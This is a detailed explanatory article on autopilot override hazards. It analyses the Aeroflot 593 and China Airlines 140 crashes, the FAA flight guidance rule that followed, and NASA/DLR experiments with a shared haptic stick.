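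The aircraft was flying from Moscow to Hong Kong with 63 passengers and 12 crew. It was cruising over Siberia at 10,100 metres (about 33,000 feet) in good weather, with the autopilot in route-following mode. The Russian Ministry of Transport's official *Report on the investigation into the crash of A310-308, registration F-OGQS* draws on both flight recorders, simulators and a test rig at Airbus in Toulouse, and test flights in another A310. Its times are in UTC, seven hours behind local time.

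The captain in command was resting in the passenger cabin. A relief captain, Yaroslav Kudrinsky, was in the left seat, and the co-pilot, Igor Piskarev, was in the right. Kudrinsky's children, 13-year-old Yana and 15-year-old Eldar, had come into the cockpit, as had V. E. Makarov, another of the airline's pilots travelling as a passenger. At 17:43:30 Kudrinsky gave his seat to Yana. He did not hand control to Piskarev, so he was still responsible for flying the aircraft.

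### The same turn, twice

At 17:47:06 Kudrinsky invited Yana to "fly the aeroplane a bit". He engaged heading select and turned the knob to a heading more than 15 degrees left of the current one. Once the aircraft had banked 19 or 20 degrees, he turned the knob back to the right. As the aircraft rolled into a right bank, he switched back to the route-following mode. The autopilot returned the aircraft to its planned heading of 102 degrees, and Yana left the seat.

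He then repeated the demonstration for his son.

| | Yana in the seat | Eldar in the seat |
|---|---|---|
| Left turn begins | 17:47:10 | 17:54:44 |
| Greatest left bank | 23 degrees | 21.5 degrees |
| Knob turned back to the right | At 19 to 20 degrees of left bank | At 17 to 19 degrees of left bank |
| Route-following mode engaged | At 6 to 8 degrees of right bank | At 3 to 5 degrees of right bank |
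| Largest mismatch between the ailerons | 1 degree | 3 to 3.2 degrees |
| Estimated force on the wheels | 2 to 4 kg at most | 11 to 13 kg |
| Result | Aircraft back on its planned heading | Autopilot disconnected from the ailerons |

The investigators had to work out the forces from the aileron positions on the flight data recorder. The two ailerons normally move equally in opposite directions. If someone holds a wheel while the autopilot is moving the linkage, the linkage stretches and the ailerons no longer match. On the first turn, the mismatch never exceeded one degree, which is about what the stretch and play in the linkage would produce anyway. Yana may have had her hands on the wheel, but she was not resisting it.

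Eldar asked at 17:54:25 whether he could turn the wheel, and his father agreed. At 17:54:39, before his father had changed anything on the autopilot's panel, Eldar turned the wheel 3 or 4 degrees to the left and held it there for three seconds. The autopilot was still following the route, so it moved the right aileron to oppose the roll. The force on the wheel rose to about 10 kilograms (22 pounds).

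At 17:54:44 Kudrinsky engaged heading select and turned the knob to the left. The autopilot was driving the linkage in the direction Eldar was already pushing, so the force on the wheel fell. To a boy who had never flown, the aircraft seemed to be turning left because he had turned the wheel left.

From 17:54:58, someone held one or both wheels 3 to 5 degrees to the right. At first this caused little trouble, because the autopilot was also rolling the aircraft to the right. Kudrinsky engaged the route-following mode at 17:55:07, and the bank settled at 15 degrees. Five seconds later, Yana began talking to him, and he stopped watching his son and the instruments.

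By 17:55:25 the aircraft was approaching its course, and the autopilot had to move the ailerons the other way to remove the right bank while somebody was holding the wheels still. The force rose to between 11 and 13 kilograms (24 to 29 pounds). At that point a torque limiter, a safety device that lets a pilot overpower the autopilot, began to disconnect the aileron actuator from the linkage. It had finished by 17:55:29.

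This could happen without a sudden or violent movement. Holding the wheel in place was harmless until the autopilot had to move it to end the turn, when the same hold became an override.

The autopilot stayed engaged in pitch and kept holding the altitude. Roll was now under manual control, although no one in the cockpit had chosen that. Unlike a supervisory override, this one did not end when the force on the wheel stopped, and the recorder showed no sign that the aileron actuator ever re-engaged.

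### Why nobody noticed

The A310 had no light or sound to indicate that the actuator had declutched, and the mode display continued to show the mode the crew had selected earlier. Kudrinsky had last selected the route-following mode, so a pilot who checked the display would have had reason to think the autopilot was steering the aircraft back to its course.

This fault is worse than the ones on Korean Air Lines 007 and Eastern 401, where the crews could have noticed that a label was missing. On flight 593, the label was present but wrong. Airbus now asks pilots to read the mode display after every change, but doing so here would have reinforced the mistake, which the crew could have detected only from the aircraft's attitude.

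Piskarev might have felt the release through his hands, because the total force on the wheels immediately fell from 11–13 kilograms to 5–7. The investigators thought an experienced pilot could not have missed this if he had been the only one holding a wheel. But they concluded that Eldar and Piskarev were both holding their wheels. If they shared the force equally, each would have felt it fall from about 6 kilograms to about 3, and Piskarev could easily have taken the change for something the boy was doing.

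The ailerons also provide evidence that two people were applying force to the control wheels. If only one wheel is held steady while the autopilot flies a turn, the right aileron moves smoothly. During the four seconds of the release it oscillated, and simulator tests reproduced the oscillation with pressure on both wheels. The investigators could not establish how the force was divided between the two wheels as it built up. They ruled out a jam in the linkage because the ailerons moved normally later in the flight.

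The crew also could not have known how little force would declutch the actuator. Airbus' operating manual for the A310 gave the figure as 15 to 17 kilograms, at least 2 kilograms more than the force at which the release began. The manual told pilots not to work against an engaged autopilot, but the investigators thought that Kudrinsky and Piskarev may not have known how the release worked or what to do after it, because the manual and their training did not cover it adequately.

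Kudrinsky could not have noticed the release by looking at the control wheels, because they were close to neutral, much as they would have been with the autopilot steering.

#### The warning light that was not there

The official report, in translation, found that the aircraft had "no warning indicators (lights or aural signals)" for the declutching. The Russian original, the Russian Ministry of Transport's *Акт по результатам расследования катастрофы самолета А310-308 F-OGQS* (1995), says the same. Aviation Safety Network's *Accident Airbus A310-304 F-OGQS, Wednesday 23 March 1994*, the database entry most readers will come across first, also notes the lack of a warning. Many retellings nevertheless say that a warning light came on silently and the pilots missed it, sometimes explaining that they were used to the audible warnings of Soviet aircraft. MiGFlug's *Aeroflot 593* (2026), a blog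 post, calls this "the popular version" and corrects it.

An autopilot warning finally sounded at 17:56:11, when force on the control column disconnected automatic pitch control as well. By then the aircraft had been without automatic roll control for more than 40 seconds and was in a steep dive.

The error changes the lesson of the accident. The designers had provided no signal of any kind, and the information on the display was false. If a light had come on, the crew would have failed to read an instrument, and a louder alert might have been the answer.

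### Holding altitude in a bank that nobody controlled

The right bank grew slowly from 17:55:28 and reached 20 degrees by 17:55:36. The roll rate was still no more than one degree a second and was increasing too gradually for anyone to feel. It was night, so there was probably little to see outside. Then one of the control wheels moved slightly further to the right. With the actuator declutched, this took only another 1 or 2 kilograms of force, and the roll rate increased to between 2 and 2.5 degrees a second.

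Eldar was the first to notice the turn. At 17:55:36 he asked, "Why is it turning?" His father asked whether it was turning by itself, and Eldar said it was.

The pilots then tried to explain the turn. Makarov suggested that the aircraft was entering a holding area, where aircraft fly circuits while they wait, and Piskarev agreed. They may have been looking at a false course line on the navigation display. The A310's display had shown such lines, as arcs or circles, in the simulator, on a test flight and in the airline's own service, and the system's designer did not rule them out. Or Makarov may have guessed, and the others believed him. In either case, the pilots assumed that the autopilot was turning the aircraft on purpose, and they looked for the reason when they should have looked at the bank angle. The bank angle passed 45 degrees, the aircraft's operating limit, at 17:55:49, just as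 Piskarev answered "Of course" to Kudrinsky's question about the holding area.

The half of the autopilot that still worked now made things worse. The lift needed in a level turn grows with the bank angle *φ*:

lift / weight = 1 / cos *φ*

At 15 degrees of bank, the wings need 4 per cent more lift than in straight flight. At 45 degrees they need 41 per cent more, at 50 degrees 56 per cent more and at 63 degrees more than twice as much. The autopilot therefore kept raising the nose to hold the altitude as the bank increased. The recorder shows a load of 1.6 times normal gravity at a bank just over 50 degrees, close to what the formula gives.

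A wing produces more lift as it meets the air at a steeper angle, called the angle of attack, but only up to a point. In the cruise this angle had been about 2 degrees. At 17:55:52 it reached 4 to 4.5 degrees, and the airflow over the wing began to break up and shake the aircraft. Within another two seconds it rose to 10 degrees, although the elevators had hardly moved. Test pilots flying an A310 by hand that August met the same pitch-up, but an automatic stability function made it much slower, and they corrected it in time.

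Altitude hold worked as designed throughout. It was safe in the turn with Yana because another part of the autopilot kept the bank below 25 degrees. When that part disconnected, altitude hold stayed on, and the investigators found that it brought the aircraft to the high angle of attack. If the whole autopilot had disengaged, the aircraft would still have rolled, but the autopilot would not have kept raising the nose.

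### Two minutes of recovery attempts

The extra weight probably alerted Makarov, who called out "Hey, guys!" at about 17:55:50. When the shaking began, Kudrinsky shouted to hold the column, meaning that someone should stop the roll. Piskarev understood him and turned his wheel hard to the left at 17:55:54, with the bank at 63 degrees. The left wheel stayed near neutral for three or four seconds, perhaps because Eldar took the words literally and held it still.

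The blocked wheel kept the left aileron and three of the five left-wing spoilers from moving. This probably mattered less than it sounds, since the investigators found that it was not decisive at such a high angle of attack, when the ailerons had already lost much of their effect. Piskarev needed to disconnect the autopilot and push the nose down before he tried to level the wings, and he did neither. As the aircraft lost height, the autopilot moved the elevator further up, and the aircraft stalled.

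For the next 21 seconds Kudrinsky and Makarov shouted directions to turn left, and Piskarev called out "The other way!", probably to Eldar. Eldar was following his father's and Makarov's orders, and his movements of the left wheel interfered with Piskarev's. Kudrinsky repeatedly told his son to get out of the seat, but the seat was close to the cockpit wall and the forces of the manoeuvre pressed the boy down. Piskarev was 160 centimetres tall and his seat was almost as far back as it would go, so his feet did not reach the pedals.

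The alarms were poorly prioritized for this emergency. The altitude alert and the autopilot disconnect warning had priority over the stall warning, so the stall warning began five seconds late and lasted four seconds. The aircraft banked to about 90 degrees and dived, with its nose as much as 50 degrees below the horizon.

At 17:56:18 Piskarev saw the ground and regained his orientation. He had brought the aircraft out of the roll, but it was accelerating rapidly to about 400 knots. He pulled the column back almost to the stop and called for idle thrust. The pull-out exceeded 4.5 g, which was beyond the structural limit, and the aircraft then climbed so steeply that by 17:56:41 it had slowed to between 100 and 120 knots, and it stalled again. Someone pushed the left rudder pedal, perhaps Eldar climbing out of the seat or Kudrinsky climbing in, and the aircraft entered a spin.

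Kudrinsky was back in his seat at 17:56:55. By 17:57:11 the speed had recovered to 200 knots and the rotation had slowed. The investigators saw every reason to believe that the aircraft would have become controllable at this point if the elevator had been moved, even if only to neutral. But the column was still fully back, so the nose rose and the speed fell again. This finding partly supports the popular claim that the crew needed only to let go of the controls, though the claim goes somewhat further. Neither pilot had been trained to recover from such attitudes.

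Kudrinsky stopped the rotation again at 17:57:56, at a height of 300 to 400 metres. Five seconds later the aircraft hit a wooded hillside near Mezhdurechensk, killing all 75 people on board.

### Discipline and design

The Russian Ministry of Transport attributed the crash to a combination of eight factors, which it did not rank. The first two listed were Kudrinsky's decision to let his son sit at the controls and intervene in the flying, and his use of the autopilot for demonstrations while out of his seat. Both broke the Russian operating rules, which barred people without duties from the cockpit and required one pilot to monitor the aircraft's attitude continuously. The investigators condemned an "utterly careless and irresponsible disregard of flight safety" by both pilots.

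This judgement is fair. If Kudrinsky had stayed in his seat, Eldar would not have been holding the wheel. The monitoring rule was just as important, because the attitude instruments worked and nobody was reading them. Kudrinsky, standing behind the left seat, may not have been able to see his instrument, but nothing is recorded as blocking Piskarev's view of his own. A pilot who glanced at the bank angle at any time between 17:55:36 and 17:55:46 would have seen that the aircraft was banked more steeply than the autopilot should have flown it, and could still have levelled the wings.

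Yet the crew broke most of the same rules during the first turn, which ended safely. The two turns differed in the force on the wheel and the way the autopilot responded to it. If the investigators were right about Piskarev, part of that force came from a qualified pilot in his proper seat. On Eastern 401 and the Air India Express flight, there were no children in the cockpit, and pilots probably disturbed the autopilot by accident. A manufacturer has to expect that someone will lean on the controls or hold them a little too firmly.

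The Soviet airworthiness standard cited by the investigators already required a signal noticeable enough for pilots to detect an involuntary disconnection in time, and gave accidental movement of the controls as one possible cause. ICAO's 1987 technical manual also called for an indication when a mode changed or disengaged inadvertently. Four of the eight factors concern what the crew did or failed to notice after the release. The investigators thought a signal like the one the standard required could have let the crew detect the release in time.

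The investigators' timings indicate roughly how much that signal would have helped. Piskarev began to counter the roll six seconds after the aircraft passed 45 degrees, which they considered an average reaction. They calculated that, with the same delay, he could have stopped the roll if he had been reacting to a bank of no more than 40 degrees. An alert at 17:55:29 would have come at about 15 degrees, and six seconds later the bank was still only about 20. Even Kudrinsky, who the investigators estimated needed 10 or 11 seconds to take in the instruments after his long distraction, would have had time to call for a correction.

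The Ministry also thought that a strong alarm for exceeding the bank limit could have helped. That seems less certain, since by the same calculation an average reaction at 45 degrees would already have been too late. A signal at the moment of release would have given the crew about 20 seconds more.

These estimates assume that the crew would have understood the alert. Pilots who did not know that the autopilot could release one axis might have lost several seconds wondering what it meant, as they did with the turn itself. A full disconnection would have been easier to recognise, because every pilot knows that the ordinary autopilot warning means someone must take the controls.

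The investigators recommended stricter cockpit discipline, training in recovery from unusual attitudes, and work with the aircraft's designers to stop the autopilot from releasing the ailerons without warning. *Autopilot overriding protection* (1996), from the French aviation authority DGAC, and the FAA's *Airworthiness Directives; Airbus Model A310 and A300-600 Series Airplanes* (1998) both required changes to the A310's autopilot, but they addressed a different hazard, in which a pilot pushes against the autopilot in pitch and the trim moves against the pilot.

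## China Airlines 140 and the rule on overriding an autopilot

The trim hazard behind those two directives had already destroyed an aircraft. On 26 April 1994, five weeks after the loss of Aeroflot 593, a China Airlines Airbus A300-600 stalled and crashed beside the runway at Nagoya, Japan. For half a minute the first officer had pushed the nose down while the engaged autopilot trimmed the aircraft nose up. The crash killed 264 of the 271 people on board and seriously injured the other seven, all passengers.

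At Nagoya, force on the column moved the elevators but left the autopilot in control of the rest of the tail, whereas on Aeroflot 593 force on the wheel disconnected the autopilot from the ailerons. Unless another source is named, the figures below come from the official Japanese account, the Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission's *Aircraft Accident Investigation Report* (1996). Its times are in UTC, nine hours behind local time.

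### A go-around by mistake

Flight 140 from Taipei was approaching Nagoya at night in good visibility. The first officer had switched off both autopilots at 11:11:36 and was flying the approach by hand. At 11:14:05, at about 1,070 feet, he accidentally triggered the go lever, which commands a go-around. On the A300-600 this lever sits under the thrust lever's knob and moves in the same direction as a pilot's fingers closing around the knob. The investigators thought he might have mistaken the go lever for the button that disconnects the autothrottle, or triggered it while adjusting the thrust.

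The thrust rose and the flight director changed to go-around mode. The aircraft levelled off for about 15 seconds and ended up above the glide path. The captain said that the first officer had triggered the lever and told him to "disengage it".

The crew could have accepted the go-around and climbed away. Instead, they tried to rejoin the approach, but they probably didn't know how to leave go-around mode. To leave it, a pilot had to select both a different lateral mode and a different vertical mode. Pressing the land mode button had no effect, and the investigators thought the crew had probably tried only that.

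At 11:14:18 one of the pilots engaged both autopilots. The investigators could not establish which pilot did it, or whether the other pilot knew. The crew may have hoped that the autopilots would bring them back to the glide path. But the flight director was still in go-around mode, so the autopilots engaged in that mode too and began commanding a climb.

### How the trim worked against the push

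An A300's tail controls pitch in two ways. Pilots use the control column to move the elevators, which are hinged to the back of the tailplane. The angle of the whole tailplane can also change. This adjustment, called trim, stays in place so that pilots don't have to keep pushing or pulling on the column.

When the autopilot is on, it does the trimming. The Transportation Safety Board of Canada's *Aviation Investigation Report A95H0004*, on an incident involving the closely related A310, describes automatic trim as an integration of the autopilot's elevator command. In simplified form:

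rate of tailplane movement = *r* × autopilot's elevator command, up to a limit

In ordinary flight, the tailplane moves until the elevator command returns to zero. The elevators are then neutral, so the aircraft doesn't pitch suddenly when the autopilot disengages. At Nagoya the command could not return to zero, because the first officer was holding the elevators down while the autopilot was commanding them up. The tailplane kept moving until it reached its limit.

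| Time | Event | Tailplane, nose up | Elevators, nose down |
|---|---|---|---|
| 11:14:05 | First officer triggers the go lever | 5.3° | 0 to 1° |
| 11:14:18 | Autopilots engage | 5.3° | 3.5° |
| About 11:14:36 | Tailplane reaches its limit | 12.3° | 8.5° |
| 11:14:57 | Thrust increases automatically | 12.3° | 9.9° |

The tailplane moved seven degrees in about 18 seconds. The tailplane and elevators together have about three times the area of the elevators alone, so moving the tailplane one degree has considerably more effect than moving the elevators one degree. If it had twice the effect, a figure assumed here for illustration, the first officer would have needed 14 degrees of elevator to cancel the trim. At 9.9 degrees, he would have cancelled only about five of the seven degrees, and the nose would have kept rising.

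The pilot wanted only a small correction to the flight path, but the autopilot kept adding trim for as long as he pushed on the controls. The size of the upset therefore depended much more on how long he pushed than on how large a correction he wanted.

At first the push seemed to work. When the tailplane reached its limit, the aircraft was descending at about 1,000 feet a minute. A three-degree glide path at 140 knots needs only about 740, so the aircraft was returning to the glide path. To the captain, who was probably looking out at the runway, the approach would have appeared to be recovering.

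The first officer had a better clue in how heavy the column felt. The cockpit recorder picked up clicks at 11:14:20, 11:14:34 and 11:14:39, probably from his trim switch as he tried to relieve the force. The switch does not work while an autopilot is engaged. He did not tell the captain how hard he had to push.

Two wheels beside the centre pedestal turned as the tailplane moved, and two indicators showed its position, but they were outside the pilots' normal line of sight in a dark cockpit. Airbus had originally designed the A300-600 to make a sound, the "whooler", when the tailplane moved in either manual or automatic flight. The British authority asked Airbus to reduce excessive use of the warning during automatic landings, and Airbus removed it entirely for flight with the autopilot in command.

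### The release and the stall

The first officer disengaged both autopilots at 11:14:49, at about 700 feet, but the tailplane stayed where it was. Two seconds later he told the captain, "I still cannot push it down".

His trim switch would now have worked. According to the Transportation Safety Board of Canada, the switches on the A310 can move the tailplane by up to 0.9 degrees a second at low speed. If the A300-600's tailplane moved as fast, holding the switch for about eight seconds would have undone the seven degrees.

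Eight seconds after the autopilots disengaged, the speed had fallen to 127 knots and the wing was meeting the air at more than 11.5 degrees. This triggered alpha floor, a protection that adds thrust to prevent a stall. Because the A300's engines hang below the wings, the extra thrust also pushed the nose up, and the elevators had little capacity left to counter it.

The captain took over at 11:15:03. He pushed the column fully forward and reduced the thrust, but the aircraft began to climb. At 11:15:11, with the nose more than 21 degrees up, he gave up the landing and applied full thrust for a go-around. The pitch rose to almost 53 degrees. The aircraft stalled at about 11:15:25, reached 1,730 feet, and hit the ground at 11:15:45, 100 seconds after the first officer had touched the go lever. The captain had used the trim switch only in short bursts, which suggested to the investigators that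 he never knew the tailplane's position.

#### What the captain knew

Unlike many of the pilots in Sarter and Woods's studies, who missed or misunderstood a mode change, the captain had read the mode display correctly. He told the first officer at 11:14:30, and again at 11:14:45, that the aircraft was in go-around mode, but he still didn't get it out of that mode.

The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission offered three possible reasons why the captain kept telling the first officer to push. He may not have realised that the autopilots were on. He may have thought the first officer had already left go-around mode. Or he may have believed that a pilot could safely overpower the autopilot, a belief he could have formed flying the Boeing 747. The A300-600's design also supported this belief, because it allowed a supervisory override while the autopilot was capturing the glide path, although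 the same push was dangerous in go-around mode.

The operating manual contained a caution that the override was there to protect pilots if the autopilot behaved abnormally, and that they should not push against an autopilot that was working normally. It gave no criterion for telling the two situations apart. A pilot whose aircraft would not descend could easily conclude that the autopilot was faulty.

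Of the 12 causal factors the Japanese investigators listed, six involve the design of the aircraft, its manual or a modification it lacked. *Airbus 300B4-622R*, the FAA's account of the accident and its lessons, understates this by saying that the investigation focused primarily on crew error. The crew also made serious errors. They continued an approach they could have abandoned and never confirmed that the mode had changed, and the captain took over late.

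### Three earlier upsets

Pilots had fought the automatic trim on Airbus aircraft at least three times before, and each time the crew recovered. The FAA gives these details:

| Date | Aircraft | Mode the crew pushed against | Highest pitch | Lowest speed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 March 1985 | A300-600 | Altitude hold | 24° | About 119 knots |
| 9 January 1989, Helsinki | A300B4 | Go-around, triggered by accident | Over 35° | 94 knots |
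| 11 February 1991, Moscow | A310 | Go-around, selected on purpose | About 88° | 30 knots |

The Moscow crew wanted a gentler climb than the autopilot was flying, so the pilot pushed on the column. The tailplane went to 12 degrees nose up and the elevators to 14 degrees nose down. Then the autopilot changed to altitude capture, a mode in which a hard enough push did disengage it. The pilot was still pushing, so the autopilot disengaged with the tailplane near its limit. The aircraft pitched up almost vertically, stalled and dived, and repeated the cycle until it reached 11,755 feet. Throughout, the crew believed the autopilot was still on.

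An autopilot that disengages when a pilot pushes on the controls is therefore safe only if it disengages before much trim has built up. In Moscow, the trim had already built up, and the disengagement set off the upset.

#### A modification that waited for a repair

After the 1985 incident, Airbus developed a change that disengaged the autopilot when a pilot pushed or pulled the column with more than 15 kilograms (33 pounds) of force. The French authority approved it in March 1988. The change did not apply in go-around mode, or in the final part of an automatic landing below 400 feet. The Nagoya aircraft was built with this change, but it crashed after the crew overrode the autopilot in one of the excluded modes.

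In June 1993, Airbus issued a service bulletin that extended the function to go-around mode above 400 feet. The Aircraft Accident Investigation Commission concluded that this change would have disengaged the autopilots at Nagoya and prevented the mistrim. The autopilots were on only between about 1,040 and 700 feet, above the 400-foot limit.

Airbus had classed the bulletin as "recommended". China Airlines decided to modify each flight control computer when it next needed repair, and none needed repair in the ten months before the crash. The investigators thought Airbus had contributed a good deal to that decision by not clearly explaining the technical background of the three incidents. They also thought the French authority should have made the change compulsory sooner.

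The French authority made the Airbus modification mandatory in August 1994 and gave airlines 24 months to comply. The FAA allowed only 60 days from 2 November. The NTSB (1994) had asked for more in a letter to the FAA that August. It wanted the autopilot to disconnect at a specified force on the controls in every mode and at every height, and wanted an alert whenever the tailplane moved, whatever had commanded the movement. Both requests addressed a gap in the modification that the Japanese investigators pointed out. Below 400 feet, a pilot who held the nose down in a go-around could still drive the tailplane to its limit.

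### From Nagoya to the 2006 rule

When China Airlines 140 crashed at Nagoya, the US certification rule on autopilots required that pilots be able to disengage the autopilot quickly, so that it could not interfere with their control. The rule did not cover what should happen if they pushed against the autopilot without disengaging it.

The crash of China Airlines 140 at Nagoya prompted the study that an FAA human factors team published in June 1996, according to *Flight Guidance Systems* (2006), a proposal from EASA, Europe's aviation safety agency. The team found that the combined actions of pilots and autopilot could leave an aircraft dangerously out of trim, and it recommended updating the standards for flight guidance systems.

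The FAA then turned to its Aviation Rulemaking Advisory Committee, through which industry and regulators advise it on new rules. In a task notice of August 1997, reproduced in the FAA's *Automatic Flight Control and Guidance System* (1997), it asked the committee to update the US rule, bring it into line with Europe's, and review the human factors team's recommendations. The committee had 18 months, but its recommendation went to the FAA on 26 April 2002, eight years after the crash.

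The working group listed 11 accidents and incidents that the new rule might have prevented or made less serious. The list included Nagoya, the Moscow upset and the Strasbourg crash. The group called this a "very subjective assessment" and would not claim that the rule would certainly have prevented any of them.

Its reason for the new paragraph on overrides was that several accidents and incidents, some fatal, had followed a crew's override of the autopilot. It did not single out Nagoya there. The recommendations it reviewed included three by the NTSB from 1999, one of which concerned the autopilot of the McDonnell Douglas MD-11. Nagoya led to the study that helped start the rulemaking, but the override paragraph was based on more than one accident.

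The group considered prohibiting overrides and decided against it. If an autopilot fails and will not disengage, overpowering it may be the crew's last way to regain control. The FAA adopted the new rule as Amendment 25-119, which took effect on 11 May 2006.

### What the rule requires

The Code of Federal Regulations' *§ 25.1329 Flight guidance system* applies to the certification of transport aircraft. These are the paragraphs that matter most when a pilot changes part of what the automation is doing:

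| Paragraph | Requirement |
|---|---|
| (c) | Engaging the system, or switching a mode or sensor, may cause no more than a minor transient |
| (d) | Disengaging any automatic control function in normal conditions may cause no more than a minor transient |
| (e) | Disengaging one in rare or abnormal conditions may cause no more than a significant transient |
| (f) | Labels must show what a knob such as heading select does and which way it moves, where confusion is possible |
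| (i) | The display must show the current mode, armed modes, transitions and reversions |
| (j) | Each pilot must get a visible and audible warning after the autopilot disengages |
| (l) | The autopilot may not create a potential hazard when the crew applies an override force |
| (m) | The crew must be able to move the thrust levers against the autothrust without excessive force or a potential hazard |

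The working group had wanted paragraph (f) to also require that knobs for settings such as heading and vertical speed follow the same direction conventions as other cockpit controls, but the adopted text keeps only the labelling requirement. The warning in paragraph (j) was already in the European rule and was new to the American one.

#### Minor and significant transients

Paragraph (n) defines a transient as a disturbance in the aircraft's control or flight path that is not consistent with the crew's inputs or the weather. A minor transient does not significantly reduce safety margins, and handling it is well within the crew's abilities. A significant transient may reduce those margins significantly and may cause non-fatal injuries, but recovering from it must not take exceptional skill, alertness or strength.

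The effect of disengaging an autopilot can vary widely, even on the same aircraft. In March 1995, the autopilot of an A310 flown by the Romanian airline TAROM disengaged in the cruise over Quebec, and the nose pitched up. The load reached 1.94 times normal gravity within five seconds, and the aircraft climbed about 5,500 feet and set off the stall warning. Nobody had been overriding the autopilot, and the Transportation Safety Board of Canada traced the initial pitch-up to an incorrectly adjusted autopilot servo. After mechanics corrected the adjustment, pilots who disengaged the autopilot felt only slight bumps and a tendency to climb at 100 to 200 feet a minute.

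Those bumps were clearly minor. The original upset is harder to classify, because the board blamed the stall on the crew's ineffective or inappropriate use of the controls, and another crew might have recovered without exceptional skill. Deciding whether a transient is significant or worse requires judging what an ordinary pilot can do.

Paragraphs (c) to (e) alone would not have fit the Nagoya accident well. When the first officer disengaged the autopilots, the aircraft did not jump, because he was already holding most of the trim with the elevators. The upset developed over the following seconds as the speed fell and the thrust rose. The disengagement warning sounded, but it indicated only that he was now flying, and he also needed to know that the tailplane was at its limit. Paragraph (l) deals with the cause more directly, since it covers what the autopilot does during the push.

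### How hard a push, and for how long

Paragraph (l) sets no force, time limit or angle, so manufacturers turn to the FAA's circular on approving flight guidance systems for these. The circular defines an override by the crew's intention, which may be to prevent an engaged function from acting, to oppose it or to alter it, but an autopilot can measure only force, movement and time.

The FAA advises that an autopilot that disengages automatically should do so when a pilot applies a "significant" force, meaning one consistent with an intention to overpower it. It should stay engaged if a pilot bumps the column while getting into or out of the seat. The FAA says, for example, that 25 pounds at the column or wheel has counted as significant on some aircraft types when not on approach. It has accepted higher forces for some approaches, landings and go-arounds, to avoid unwanted disengagements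 close to the ground.

The 25-pound figure is an example, not a limit. The copilot's first push on the Air India Express 737 was about 20 pounds, so an autopilot with a 25-pound threshold would have stayed engaged.

The FAA advises that a sustained force below the threshold should not lead to a hazard either, for example if the automatic trim keeps running and upsets the aircraft when the autopilot disengages. A manufacturer may build an autopilot that never disengages in response to force, but it must then show that a long override is safe. An alert and a crew procedure can be part of that evidence.

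The circular also calls for an alert to the crew, under the heading "bark before bite", if the autopilot is still engaged and is holding the aircraft in a state that would be hard to fly by hand, such as badly out of trim. At Nagoya, such an alert could have come before 11:14:36, more than ten seconds before the first officer disengaged the autopilots.

The cover of the circular's current edition describes the revisions as minor and related to new icing rules. The FAA's listing does not summarise Change 2.

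The rule EASA proposed in 2006 is almost the same as the American one because both came from the same working group. One difference is in the override paragraph, where EASA kept the group's wording that the autopilot must not create an "unsafe condition", while the FAA wrote "potential hazard". The American phrase seems slightly broader, since a tailplane moving slowly towards its limit is a potential hazard well before the aircraft becomes unsafe to fly.

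### A light push that lasts a minute

If a pilot in cruise rests her forearm on the column and pushes it forward with 10 pounds of force for a minute, the autopilot stays engaged and no disengagement warning sounds, because the force is well below 25 pounds.

If 10 pounds of force is too little to move the elevators, and the trim responds only to the elevator command, the tailplane will not drift out of trim. If the force does move them, the trim may start to oppose her input. With the flaps retracted, the A310's automatic trim moves the tailplane by at most 0.066 degrees a second, or 4 degrees a minute, and each degree has far more effect at cruising speed than on an approach. With the flaps out, the tailplane would reach its limit within 20 seconds at the rate recorded at Nagoya.

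A design that allowed this would fail paragraph (l), even though the pilot never pushed hard enough to disengage the autopilot. The 1993 Airbus modification would not have helped her, because its threshold was 33 pounds. A force threshold doesn't limit how long a pilot can push against the autopilot with less force than that.

The designer can solve the problem in several ways, each with a drawback:

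- The autopilot can disengage at a lower force, but then an accidental bump may leave nobody flying until the crew reacts.
- It can disengage after a light force has lasted for a few seconds, but by then some trim may have built up.
- It can stop trimming as soon as the pilot opposes it. The tailplane then stays put, but the autopilot may still be commanding the elevators the other way, and the nose can jump when she lets go.
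- It can sound an alert when the trim runs for too long. Pilots may come to ignore the alert if it also sounds in normal flight, and the manufacturer may be tempted to remove it, as Airbus did with the whooler.

The rule allows any of these, or a combination, as long as the result is not a potential hazard. It does not specify how hard or how long a test pilot should push or pull on the column to prove this.

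## Experiments in which pilot and automation share control

On certified airliners, the rule on overrides exists to limit the harm when a pilot pushes against an engaged autopilot. Some researchers have tried to make that push useful. In one set of experiments, the pilot and the automation both move the same stick. In another, the pilot judges how serious a failure is and how much performance to give up, and the automation steers.

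### The horse and the reins

The shared stick was inspired by horse riding. A rider can read a map while a well-trained horse finds its own way between the trees, and she can feel where it is going through the reins. If she wants more control, she shortens the reins. In *Application of the H-Mode, a Design and Interaction Concept*, Goodrich, Flemisch and colleagues describe an aircraft control system that NASA and DLR, the German aerospace centre, developed on this model.

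The H-mode uses a haptic stick, which has motors that can push against the pilot's hand. With a tight rein, the pilot steers, and the automation pushes on the stick only if the aircraft approaches a hazard. With a loose rein, the automation follows a path and moves the stick as it steers, so a pilot holding it lightly can feel each command.

In simplified form:

stick deflection = (pilot's force + automation's force) / stiffness of the stick

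The aircraft responds only to the stick's deflection. Suppose the stick moves one degree for each pound of force, and the automation pushes it left with 4 pounds to avoid a radio mast. If the pilot doesn't resist, the stick moves 4 degrees left and the aircraft turns. If she pushes right with 4 pounds, the stick stays centred. If she pushes right with 7 pounds, it moves 3 degrees right, and she can feel how strongly the automation is opposing her. Designers can make the automation's push easy or hard to override by changing its strength.

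The pilot also chooses routes with the stick. *Haptic-Multimodal Flight Control System Update* (Goodrich, Schutte and Williams) describes a function called "point to program". The pilot turns the aircraft towards a route on her display, the display highlights it, and she pulls a trigger to make the automation join it. If she is pointing at several routes, she steps through them with a second button. Unlike the crew of American Airlines 965, who typed a letter, she has to aim the aircraft herself before the automation takes over.

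The automation can fly a stretch of the route, but the designers deliberately left the pilot to start each major turn or change of height, which a flight management computer would do itself. If she misses one, the system alerts her with increasing urgency. On an approach, she has to confirm at the decision height (the height by which she must choose whether to land) that it is safe to continue, or the aircraft climbs away. The designers hoped that these small, regular tasks would keep pilots aware of where they were. The drawback is that a pilot can forget to start the next turn or change of height, so the alerts are very important.

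### Simulator tests of the shared stick

In the first tests, a researcher acted as the automation. The participant and researcher each held a stick, and the two sticks were linked electronically. Together they controlled a simple vehicle that had to keep its distance from the one in front. The participant and researcher did not always have the same danger zones, so they had to settle on a distance by pushing and yielding. The designers used the results to choose a set of pushes, vibrations and double ticks that people found fairly intuitive. The tests directly tried out negotiation by force, but they were meant to develop the design and did not establish whether people flew better with it.

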